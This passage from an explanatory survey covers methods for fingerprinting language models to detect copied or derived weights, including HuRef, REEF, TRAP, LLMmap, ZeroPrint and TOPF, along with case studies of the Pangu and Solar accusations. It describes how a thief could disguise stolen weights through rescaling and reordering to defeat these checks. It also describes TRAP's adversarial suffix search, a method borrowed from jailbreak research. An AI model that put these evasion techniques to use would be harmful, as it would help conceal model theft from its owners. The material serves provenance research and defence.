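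The attention formula uses these two matrices only through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$, in which $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel. The thief can change $W_V$ and $W_O$ in the same way. The thief can also reorder the numbers inside every token vector, as long as the rows and columns of all the other matrices are reordered to match.

### Products that survive the rearrangement

HuRef compares products of matrices in which all these changes cancel. Let $\hat{X}$ hold the model's initial vectors for a fixed list of tokens. For each layer, Zeng and colleagues compute three tables:

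$$\hat{X}W_QW_K^\top\hat{X}^\top, \qquad \hat{X}W_VW_O\hat{X}^\top, \qquad \hat{X}W_1W_2\hat{X}^\top$$

In the attention products, $C$ is multiplied by its inverse, so the two cancel. Reordering the neurons changes the columns of $W_1$ and the rows of $W_2$ in the same way, so the product $W_1 W_2$ stays the same. In the two-neuron example, the product is 3 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) = 5 both before and after the swap. If the thief reorders the token vectors, the change to $\hat{X}$ cancels the changes to the matrices next to it.

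These products leave out the softmax and $\sigma$, so they do not describe what a layer computes, but a fingerprint only has to stay the same in a rearranged copy and differ in other models. Zeng and colleagues used 4,096 tokens and the last two layers, which gave six tables of about 17 million numbers each. The score is the cosine similarity between two models' tables. The table below compares this score with the cosine similarity of the raw weights, with LLaMA-7B as the protected model.

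| Suspect model | Origin | Raw weights | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Chinese-LLaMA | Trained further on Chinese text | 0.997 | 0.936 |
| Chinese-Alpaca | Trained further on Chinese text, then fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.914 |
| OpenLLaMA | Independent | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| LLaMA-2 | Independent | 0.015 | 0.032 |

HuRef's scores fall a little faster than the raw similarity as training continues. In a wider test of 13 derived models, the lowest score was 0.826, for a model that its developers had trained further in a new language.

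To test uniqueness strictly, Zeng and colleagues trained four small language models with the same architecture and settings, on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. The scores for all pairs were between 0.02 and 0.024. Independent models with the same architecture and training data are among the hardest cases for image classifiers, but HuRef separates such language models easily because it compares weights rather than behaviour.

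In a comparison of 24 published models, most pairs scored close to zero, but OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B, two sizes of the same Meta model, scored 0.46. The two sizes of Galactica, another Meta model, scored 0.18, as did GPT-2 and Cerebras-GPT, which come from different companies. Some separately trained models may look partly alike because they share a recipe or starting procedure.

An owner who has not released a model cannot publish the tables, because they would reveal information about the weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore convert the tables into an image. One network compresses them into a short vector, and a second turns the vector into a photorealistic image of a dog. The images for models derived from LLaMA-7B all showed similar dogs, with similar coats and backgrounds, while those for independent models showed different breeds. The owner can prove that the image comes from the model's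 weights by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. The image is meant for quick recognition, and a careful comparison still requires a numerical score.

### Comparing activations

A thief who removes neurons or layers changes the shape of the matrices, and long training can change their contents considerably. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text. The verifier runs the same $m$ texts through both models and records the output of a chosen layer. This gives a table $X$ for the suspect model and a table $Y$ for the protected one, each with one row per text and one column per dimension of the layer's output.

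The columns of $X$ and $Y$ do not correspond to each other, and there may be more of them in one model than in the other. REEF therefore uses *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which compares relations between texts. The verifier first subtracts each column's average and then computes two new tables, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, called Gram matrices. Each one lists the dot product between the activations for every pair of texts. The score is

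$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this measure is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices. It resembles sample correlation, which compares the relations between a classifier's outputs.

In the following invented example, three texts pass through a protected model, a derived model whose activations the thief has rotated by a quarter turn, and an independent model whose activations have only one column. Each column already averages zero.

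| | Protected model | Derived model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for text 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Activations for text 2 | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Activations for text 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 |
| CKA with protected model | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |

The derived model's activations differ from the protected model's, but the dot product between the activations for any two texts is the same in both models. For texts 1 and 2, it is −2 in both models and 0 in the independent model.

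Zhang and colleagues prove that reordering the columns or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves CKA unchanged. *AttnDiff* (2026) extends the proof to rotations. Reordering a layer's neurons or transforming its attention matrices in the ways described above does not change the layer's output, so those disguises do not affect REEF either.

The main experiment used Llama-2-7B as the protected model and 200 questions and answers from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Averaged over the layers, CKA was 0.959 for derived models and 0.236 for independent ones. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.997 and 0.222, so Zhang and colleagues used only that layer in later tests. They then compared REEF with HuRef on models that other developers had altered heavily:

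| Suspect model | How it was made from Llama-2-7B | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 | Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Training on 13 billion tokens | 0.500 | 0.997 |
| Code Llama | Training on 500 billion tokens | 0.255 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | Training on 700 billion tokens | 0.226 | 0.996 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | Pruning to 1.3 billion weights and further training | 0.351 | 0.968 |

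Zhang and colleagues treat HuRef scores below 0.5 as failures. That may be too strict, because a score of 0.226 is about ten times the score Zeng and colleagues measured between models with different seeds. However, 0.226 is lower than the 0.46 between the two OPT models, so no single threshold would classify all of these pairs correctly.

In another of their tests, they reordered the models' weights, a change HuRef was built to survive. HuRef scored 0.98 for Mistral-7B and 0.99 for Qwen-1.5-7B, but only 0.19 for Llama-2-7B. These scores are weak evidence about HuRef, because the reordering was probably not one that a thief could use. A proper disguise leaves a model's outputs unchanged, but a method that compares output logits scored zero for all three models in the same test.

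REEF was also difficult to evade by further training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy with an extra objective that pushed its activations away from the original's, and the copy became unusable as a language model. They tested only this kind of objective, so another training method might evade REEF and leave the copy usable.

### How high unrelated models can score

CKA has a bias that makes unrelated models look similar when the verifier uses few texts. Suppose that the activations of two models are independent random numbers, with $n$ texts and $d$ columns. In both Gram matrices, the dot product of each text with itself is about $d$, while the dot products between different texts are much smaller. Both tables are therefore dominated by their diagonals, and the cosine between them is roughly

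$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 200 texts and 8,192 columns, this is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports the same value and notes that REEF uses 200 texts. The paper recommends a debiased version of CKA, which removes the effect essentially by leaving out each text's comparison with itself.

The bias was much smaller in REEF's main experiment, where independent models averaged 0.24, because real activations vary mostly along a few directions and so behave as if they had far fewer columns. But the scores of independent models still fell as Zhang and colleagues added texts, and levelled off only after 200 to 300. The gap between derived and independent models also depended on which texts were used. It was about 0.8 with TruthfulQA and about 0.5 with ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups.

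One of REEF's reported successes shows that a model can score high against another model it doesn't descend from. FuseLLM-7B is a version of Llama-2-7B that its developers also trained to imitate two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. Its CKA was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B, and Zhang and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. But CKA is the cosine of an angle, and 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of only 1.6 degrees. If all the scores come from the same texts and layer, Llama-2-7B itself must have a CKA of at least about 0.65 with OpenLLaMA, although the two models are independent. In that case, the score of 0.67 is not evidence that FuseLLM learned anything from OpenLLaMA.

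Identifying a suspect model's exact parent is harder than separating derived from independent models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested REEF on 22 suspect models, with close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. An owner could therefore use REEF to establish which family a suspect model belongs to, but would sometimes identify the wrong parent within that family.

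Later methods combine the two approaches. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) finds the most likely way to match up the rows and columns of two models' weight matrices, then applies a debiased CKA to the matrices themselves. It classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models correctly, and took under 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. But 90 unrelated pairs are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 2 or 3 percent, and real accusations tend to involve pairs that already look suspicious.

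### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B

In July 2025, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several feed-forward parts ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen 2.5 14B is a "dense" model, with one feed-forward part per layer. Developers can turn a dense model into a mixture of experts by copying each feed-forward part several times and continuing the training, which is called upcycling. HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had done this. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen.

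The group's paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, does not compare individual weights. For each layer $l$, it takes the standard deviation of all the entries in each of the four attention matrices:

$$s_l = \mathrm{std}\big(W^{(l)}\big)$$

For $W_Q$, this gives one number per layer, and these numbers form a curve from the first layer to the last. The other three matrices give three more curves. The score is the correlation between the two models' curves, which measures whether they rise and fall at the same depths, whatever their overall level. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so the method reduces about 14 billion weights to 192 numbers.

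The correlations between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B were 0.867 for $W_Q$, 0.928 for $W_K$, 0.939 for $W_V$ and 0.973 for $W_O$, for an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7.

The twelve models were Pangu, Alibaba's Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3.1 models, an Nvidia version of one of the Llama models, and OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. Only the Llama models and OLMoE came from outside the two companies in the dispute. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues consider normal for models that share training methods. If shared methods can produce a correlation of 0.9, then 0.927 is not far outside the normal range.

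The usual range of 0.3 to 0.7 also shows that unrelated models tend to have similar curves, since curves with no common pattern would have correlations around zero. The similarity could arise if, for example, the weights in most models spread out more in the later layers. Two short curves that both rise can correlate strongly by accident. The sequences (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 3, 5, 6) have a correlation of 0.96, though they share only an upward trend. To judge the Pangu result, an investigator would need many independent models with the same depth and a similar recipe. An average over models of other sizes and designs is a weaker comparison.

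Yoon and colleagues checked their method on models known to be derived from others. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same curves as the original, as did two models that other developers had fine-tuned from Qwen 2.5 7B. The most relevant case was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba made by upcycling a dense model with 1.8 billion weights. Its curves also resembled those of the dense model, but the paper shows this only in a chart, without a correlation to compare with 0.927. These cases show that derived models have similar curves, but the accusation depends on the converse, that models with similar curves are derived. The important evidence for that is how many independent models score as high.

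Pangu's feed-forward parts, like its attention matrices, resemble those of Qwen 2.5 14B, while those of Qwen2-57B-A14B, a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, are clearly different. This makes it less likely that the resemblance is a coincidence in one kind of matrix, but it is still a comparison of summary statistics with a single control. Pangu's tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) also differs from Qwen's. Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei replaced Qwen's tokenizer and gave the new tokens random starting vectors.

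A thief could also defeat this measure with the rearrangements described earlier. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ in one layer and halving every entry of $W_K$ in the same layer leaves the model's function unchanged but moves a point on each curve. Scaling different layers by different amounts would change the curves' shape, so a low correlation would not prove that a suspect model was developed independently either.

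The correlation is a good reason to investigate further, because it is unusually high and appears in several parts of the model. Similar training recipes might also explain it, so it does not establish that Huawei copied Qwen's weights. It is even weaker evidence for the paper's other claims, that Huawei may have fabricated its technical report and that its staff probably knew of misconduct. Since both companies have published their weights, investigators can compare the individual matrices and activations with methods such as HuRef and REEF. Records from the start of Pangu's training would be more direct evidence, because they would show whether it began from random weights or from Qwen's.

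### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

In January 2026, the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI accused another Korean company, Upstage, of deriving its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The evidence was a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two models' LayerNorm weights. Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints in response, and Sionic then redid its analysis and found that the measure was misleading.

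LayerNorm keeps a model's activations within a suitable range. It rescales each token's vector and then multiplies every entry by its own learned weight. These weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, unlike the entries of the large matrices, which are both positive and negative and average about zero.

Cosine similarity is always high between vectors of positive numbers that vary little around their average. Take two unrelated vectors with $n$ entries each, where the entries have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Because the vectors are unrelated, the average product of matching entries is about 1 × 1, so the dot product is about $n$. The average squared entry is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, or 1.01, so each vector has a length of about $\sqrt{1.01n}$. The cosine similarity is therefore about

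$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{1.01n}\,\sqrt{1.01n}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = 0.99$$

For example, the vectors (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a dot product of 4.00, and each has a squared length of 4.04, so their cosine similarity is 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. Subtracting the mean of 1 from each leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), whose dot product is zero. The cosine similarity after subtracting each vector's mean is the Pearson correlation. For unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries, as in these models, it typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

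Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* applied this correction to the real weights and included two controls: INTELLECT-3, which was fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent model from Microsoft.

| Pair of models | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
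| Solar and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar is at least as similar to Microsoft's model as to GLM by the measure used in the accusation. After the correction, both similarities are close to chance, while the two models known to be related by derivation still match almost perfectly.

Reports of the dispute gave the similarity as both 96.8 percent and 0.99. The figures probably differ because similarity varies between layers. In the re-analysis, the cosine similarity between matching layers of Solar and GLM ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, with an average of 0.95 and the highest value in layer 27. The 96.8 percent figure lies within this range and could come from a different selection of layers or a different way of averaging. Unrelated vectors can produce all of these values. Their expected similarity is 0.99 if the standard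 deviation is 10 percent of the mean, 0.97 if it is 18 percent, and 0.95 if it is 23 percent.

Sionic also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM and found no sign that a thief had inserted or removed layers, which could have made layer 10 of Solar correspond to layer 12 of GLM, for example. GLM and INTELLECT-3 matched perfectly even though fine-tuning had changed over 90 percent of the LayerNorm weights in the first three layers, and fewer than 10 percent from layer 13 onwards. The match therefore can't be explained by the developers freezing these weights during fine-tuning.

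Some of the detailed figures are inconsistent. An appendix reports a standard deviation of 0.0012 for the cosine similarities between matching layers, but a single layer at 0.99 would raise it to about 0.006. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the Pearson correlation is close to zero in both the charts and the appendix.

A correlation of zero does not prove that Solar is independent. If a thief reorders the numbers in every token vector, the LayerNorm weights are reordered in the same way, and their correlation with the original falls to about zero. Reordering alone could not explain the difference here because it does not change the weights' average, which is between 0.3 and 0.4 for Solar and about 1 for GLM. But a thief could also shrink the LayerNorm weights and enlarge the next matrix to compensate. The comparison also covers only about 0.0002 percent of Solar's weights. Sionic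 concludes that LayerNorm weights cannot establish whether Solar was derived from GLM, and recommends methods such as HuRef and REEF.

Upstage's checkpoints provide a different kind of evidence because they record how the model developed. When Zeng and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights, the cosine similarity between checkpoints 50,000 steps apart was 0.56 near the start and rose to 0.94 by the end. A model that began from GLM's weights should resemble GLM most in its earliest checkpoints, whereas one that began from random weights should change rapidly at first and show no such resemblance. An investigator can test for this if the checkpoints are available and genuine.

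## Comparing the answers of language models

An owner with only black-box access to a language model has to compare written answers. Unlike a classifier's label, an answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the software usually draws each token at random, so even an unaltered copy of the model will rarely reproduce a long answer word for word. For example, if a model has a 99 percent chance of repeating each token of an earlier 200-token answer, its chance of repeating the whole answer is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 percent.

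The company that runs the suspect model also controls settings that the owner cannot see. One is the *temperature*, a number by which the software divides the logits before converting them into probabilities. If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 2 and 1, the more likely one has a probability of 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.73 at 1 and 0.62 at 2. The company can also write a system prompt that changes the model's tone, language or stated identity.

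Asking a suspect model for its name is unreliable. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) made GPT-4 Turbo answer that it was Anthropic's Claude by stating this in the system prompt. OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was GPT-4 without any such prompt, probably because its training data included other models' outputs. Asking for four random digits worked no better. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-13B all wrote 1234 every time, so the answer could not distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always wrote 4529 with its default system prompt, but 8273 with a prompt for a marketing assistant.

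### Prompts that force a chosen answer

TRAP (targeted random adversarial prompt) adapts the idea of adversarial examples to text. The owner picks a number at random, such as 4713, and writes a request $x$ for a random string of four digits. The owner then searches for a suffix $s$, a series of apparently meaningless tokens, that minimises

$$-\log \Pr_P(y^* \mid x, s)$$

Here $y^*$ is a reply containing the chosen number, and $\Pr_P$ is the probability that the protected model assigns to it. The search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), comes from research on bypassing models' safety training. At each of 1,500 steps, it uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for tokens in the suffix.

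During verification, the owner sends the request and suffix to the suspect model and checks whether the reply contains 4713. An independent model should produce that number about once in 10,000 tries, unless the suffix reveals it. In early trials, one suffix contained "forty seven" and "XIII", and Guanaco-13B consistently answered 4713. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 number-related words from the suffixes. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the ban lowered the rate at which other models gave the chosen number from 3.82 to 0.13 percent.

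They optimised 100 suffixes for each of three protected models and collected ten answers per suffix. The table shows how often the protected model and the other models gave the chosen number, in percent.

| Digits | Llama-2-7B-chat | Other models | Guanaco-7B | Other models | Vicuna-7B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3 | 0.83 | 100 | 0.81 | 96.0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 0.20 | 100 | 0.01 | 97.0 | 0.01 |
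| 5 | 76.8 | 0.001 | 96.0 | 0.001 | 75.5 | 0.001 |

A model is less likely to guess a longer number by accident, but is also harder to force to output it. The 0.001 percent figures are the calculated chance of guessing five digits, because a few thousand answers are too few to measure such a low rate. All these rates are for single answers, but an owner needs to know what share of independent models the whole test would wrongly flag.

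TRAP was built to recognise one exact model. Suffixes that worked on a 7-billion-weight model never made the 13-billion-weight version of the same model give the chosen number. That precision is a disadvantage when the suspect is an altered copy. Llama-2-7B-chat still gave the number at least 81 percent of the time at temperatures below 1, but some system prompts reduced the rate much further. The suffixes also look like gibberish, so a simple filter could block them.

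Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, changed the task to multiple-choice questions, which leaves less room for variation in the answers. For each question, the owner picks an answer $t$ that the protected model considers unlikely and uses GCG to find a prefix that makes it likely. Let $L$ be the log-odds of $t$, or $\log(p/(1-p))$ if its probability is $p$. The strength of the change is

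$$\Gamma = \min\{L_{\text{with prefix}},\; -L_{\text{without prefix}}\}$$

If the prefix raises the probability of $t$ from 0.05 to 0.9, the two values are 2.2 and 2.9, so $\Gamma$ is 2.2. The suspect's score is the share of 20 such questions on which it picks $t$. The average AUC over four protected models was 0.986, compared with 0.793 for TRAP. The prefixes with the highest $\Gamma$ did not give the best results, because they also changed independent models' answers. Classifier fingerprints have the same problem when a test input lies too far past the decision boundary.

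An owner can also insert a watermark before release by training the model to give set answers to chosen prompts. Instructional Fingerprinting teaches the model to return a secret string in response to eight strings of random characters, while Scalable Fingerprinting teaches it unusual answers to as many as 1,024 ordinary questions. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) could detect neither mark in any of three models after setting half the weights to zero. They also found that Scalable Fingerprinting failed after most of their fine-tuning runs. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, however, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured success rates above 80 percent for Scalable Fingerprinting after fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, and 0 after merging it with another model. Both groups propose spreading the mark over many answers. Gloaguen and colleagues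 train the model to favour a secret set of tokens when answering questions in French. Using 1,000 questions, they detected this mark in every altered model they tested. Hong and colleagues encode the owner's signature in the answers to 192 two-choice questions, with enough redundancy to recover it when some answers change.

### Turning answers into learned features

LLMmap is a security tool that identifies which language model an application uses. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, looked for questions that different models answer differently but that a single model answers consistently under different settings. Their list of about 50 candidates included "Who created you?", requests for harmful instructions, and sentences that mix languages. Asking how to build a bomb is useful because different models word their refusals differently, and each model's wording changes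 little with the system prompt. They selected the eight candidates that worked best together.

The fingerprint is a list of 384 numbers computed from the eight answers. An existing text-embedding network first converts each question and each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. A second network, with about 8 million weights, combines these vectors into the fingerprint. Pasquini and colleagues trained it to produce similar fingerprints for the same model under different settings and dissimilar fingerprints for different models. The settings included 60 system prompts, a range of temperatures, and templates that add retrieved documents or instructions to reason step by step. To identify a suspect model, the user computes its fingerprint and finds the closest one in a database by cosine similarity.

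LLMmap identified the right model 91 percent of the time in a test on 42 models, with settings that had not appeared in training. A simpler version that could only choose among those 42 models reached 95 percent. Accuracy was 81 percent for models left out of the second network's training and added to the database afterwards.

In the simpler version, LLMmap was least accurate on Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at 85 percent. It often confused that model with Smaug, a version fine-tuned by another company. This is an error for someone who wants to know the exact model, but an owner looking for derived models would want the two to match. LLMmap's training pushes the signatures of any two different models apart, even if one descends from the other.

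This mismatch may explain why LLMmap is much less accurate at tracing ancestry. *Beyond QA Matching* tested LLMmap and REEF on the same 22 suspects. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for five suspects and in the top three for 11, while REEF ranked it first for 15. LLMmap's AUC was about 0.70.

### Estimating sensitivity to small changes

*Reading Between the Lines* introduces ZeroPrint, which compares how much two models' answers change when the question changes slightly. The argument for this starts from a single artificial neuron with input $X$, weight $W$, constant $K$ and output

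$$Y = f(WX + K)$$

The slope of the output with respect to the input is $W f'(WX + K)$, where $W$ is also a direct multiplier. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation can reveal an unknown quantity. Under a simplifying approximation, the paper proves that the slope contains at least four times as much Fisher information about $W$ as the output does.

The theorem only loosely motivates the method. It assumes that the observer can see the slope directly, whereas ZeroPrint has to estimate slopes from a model's answers. An estimate calculated from those answers cannot contain more information about the weights than the answers do, though ZeroPrint may still be a better way of extracting that information.

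The owner starts with two unfinished pieces of code for the model to complete, and makes four variants of each by replacing some words with synonyms. The model answers each of these ten questions 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. An embedding network converts the questions and answers into vectors of 768 numbers, and the owner averages the 20 answer vectors for each question.

For variant $j$, let $\Delta x_j$ be the change in the question's vector and $\Delta y_j$ the change in the average answer's vector. ZeroPrint looks for a matrix $J$ that predicts the second from the first:

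$$\min_J \sum_j \|\Delta y_j - J\,\Delta x_j\|^2 + a\|J\|^2$$

The last term helps keep the entries small and the estimate stable. If each vector had only one number, and the question changes were 0.1 and 0.2 and the answer changes 0.3 and 0.5, the best $J$ would be (0.03 + 0.10)/(0.01 + 0.04), or 2.6, without this term and 0.13/0.06, or about 2.2, with $a = 0.01$. The fingerprint is the average of the matrices for the two pieces of code. The score is the Pearson correlation between the suspect's matrix and the protected model's.

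A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, and only four variants are available to estimate them. The fingerprint therefore describes the model's sensitivity in a few of the 768 possible directions. With 14 variants instead of four, the AUC rose from 0.720 to 0.778. When the model answered each question once instead of 20 times, the AUC fell to 0.607.

ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 on LeafBench, a collection of 149 models based on seven originals. TRAP had an AUC of 0.712 in the same test, a difference smaller than the variation the paper reports for either method. REEF, which has access to activations, reached 0.896. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, ZeroPrint detected 37 percent of derived models and REEF detected 63 percent.

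### Scoring the suspect's answers with the protected model

Yang, Liang and colleagues published TOPF (token-level probability fingerprinting) in November 2026. Only the suspect model generates answers during verification, which avoids comparing two sets of randomly drawn answers. The owner feeds these answers to the protected model and several public *reference models*, and records the probability each model assigns to every token. The owner does not need access to the suspect model's probabilities.

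Suppose the suspect replies to a prompt $x$ with the tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ For each scoring model $M_j$ and each position $t$, the owner computes

$$a_{j,t} = \log \Pr_{M_j}(r_t \mid x, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

If the protected model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and a reference model gives it 0.2, the natural logarithms are −0.51 and −1.61. Such a token is evidence that the suspect resembles the protected model. The word "America" after "the United States of" is not evidence, because every model gives it a probability close to 1. The owner needs reference models because a high probability under the protected model could just mean that the text is easy to predict.

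The values form a table with one row for each scoring model and up to 1,024 columns. An encoder, a small neural network, converts the table into a vector. Its first layers detect patterns among neighbouring tokens, and later layers relate tokens that are further apart. Yang and colleagues trained the encoder on 6,000 answers from the protected model and three reference models, each of which answered 500 prompts three times. The prompts covered mathematics, logic, programming, summarising and questions that require several facts. The encoder is trained to produce similar vectors for answers from the same model and different vectors for answers from different models. Training takes about three minutes on one high-end graphics card.

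Averaging the vectors for each model's answers gives that model's centre, $c_j$. The fingerprint consists of the encoder and these centres. To test a suspect, the owner sends it 20 prompts and averages the resulting vectors to obtain $z$. The score combines two quantities:

$$q = \frac{e^{\kappa \cos(z,\,c_P)}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa \cos(z,\,c_j)}}, \qquad \text{score} = q \cdot \cos(z, c_P)$$

$c_P$ is the protected model's centre, and the sum covers the protected model and all the reference models. The first quantity, $q$, is high when the suspect is closer to the protected model than to the references. $\kappa$ sets how strongly differences in closeness affect $q$. Multiplying by the cosine lowers the score of a suspect that is far from every centre. The invented figures below use $\kappa = 5$.

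| Suspect | Cosine with protected model | Cosines with reference models | $q$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived model | 0.9 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Independent model similar to the references | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Independent model unlike the references | 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

The first two suspects differ by only 0.2 in cosine alone, but by more than 0.5 in score. The last row shows a possible weakness. The model there is less similar to the protected model than the other independent model is, but its score is almost twice as high because it resembles the references even less. Yang and colleagues found that replacing one of the three references with another model hardly changed the results, but they tried only one such replacement.

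### Results for TOPF

Yang and colleagues tested TOPF on six protected models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are ordinary chat models, and TOPF prompted them to reason step by step. The suspect models ran at a temperature of 0.6.

The next two tables compare TOPF with three other black-box methods and three white-box ones. "Layer statistics" is the method used to accuse Huawei of deriving Pangu from Qwen. TRAP has no results for the reasoning models because its search for suffixes failed on them. The first table gives the AUC.

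| Protected model | HuRef | Layer statistics | REEF | TRAP | LLMmap | ZeroPrint | TOPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.986 | – | 0.924 | 0.693 | 0.946 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.960 | – | 0.602 | 0.700 | 0.961 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.937 | – | 0.818 | 0.702 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.875 | 0.507 | 0.685 | 0.822 |
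| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.742 | 0.779 | 0.692 | 0.832 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.903 | 0.895 | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.673 | 0.821 | 0.985 |

The second gives the share of derived models that each method detected at a false positive rate of 3 percent.

| Protected model | HuRef | Layer statistics | REEF | TRAP | LLMmap | ZeroPrint | TOPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.917 | 0.833 | 0.917 | – | 0.759 | 0.389 | 0.926 |
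| Qwen3-8B | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 | – | 0.389 | 0.407 | 0.889 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.727 | – | 0.510 | 0.412 | 0.902 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.737 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.485 | 0.507 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.693 | 0.413 | 0.521 | 0.867 |

TOPF detected about as many derived models as the best white-box method, or more, for five of the six models, but it missed almost half of those derived from the sixth, Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues suggest that this model's answers are more stable, which suits TRAP. That could explain why TRAP did well, but not why TOPF did so much worse on this model than on the other two chat models.

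Merging is a known weak point. For the DeepSeek model, TOPF's AUC was 1.000 for every kind of alteration except merging, where it was 0.114. The test included only one merged model, so this means it scored lower than almost 90 percent of the independent models. On average, at least one reference model assigned higher probabilities to the merged model's answers than the protected model did. But merging alone probably does not explain the Llama result, because the test for Qwen2.5-7B also included two merged models, and TOPF separated the derived models from the independent ones perfectly.

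In a further test, Yang and colleagues used 70 percent of the models to set a threshold halfway between the average scores of derived and independent models, then applied it to the remaining models. For Qwen2.5-7B, only 89 percent of the verdicts were correct, although the scores separated derived from independent models perfectly (AUC 1.000). The other accuracies ranged from 82 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 96 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

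TOPF needs relatively few queries. With Qwen3-8B as the protected model, three prompts gave a detection rate of 0.685 and 20 gave 0.889. Mathematics problems worked best overall and summarising tasks worst, perhaps because a long calculation gives the models more chances to differ. The prompts are ordinary questions, so a filter for gibberish would not catch them.

As with image classifiers, the same method's results vary considerably from one collection of suspects to another:

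| Method (AUC) | LeafBench | Wu and colleagues (average of four models) | Yang and colleagues (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.712 | 0.793 | 0.779–0.875 |
| LLMmap | 0.632 | – | 0.507–0.924 |
| ZeroPrint | 0.720 | 0.913 | 0.685–0.832 |
| REEF | 0.896 | – | 0.742–0.986 |

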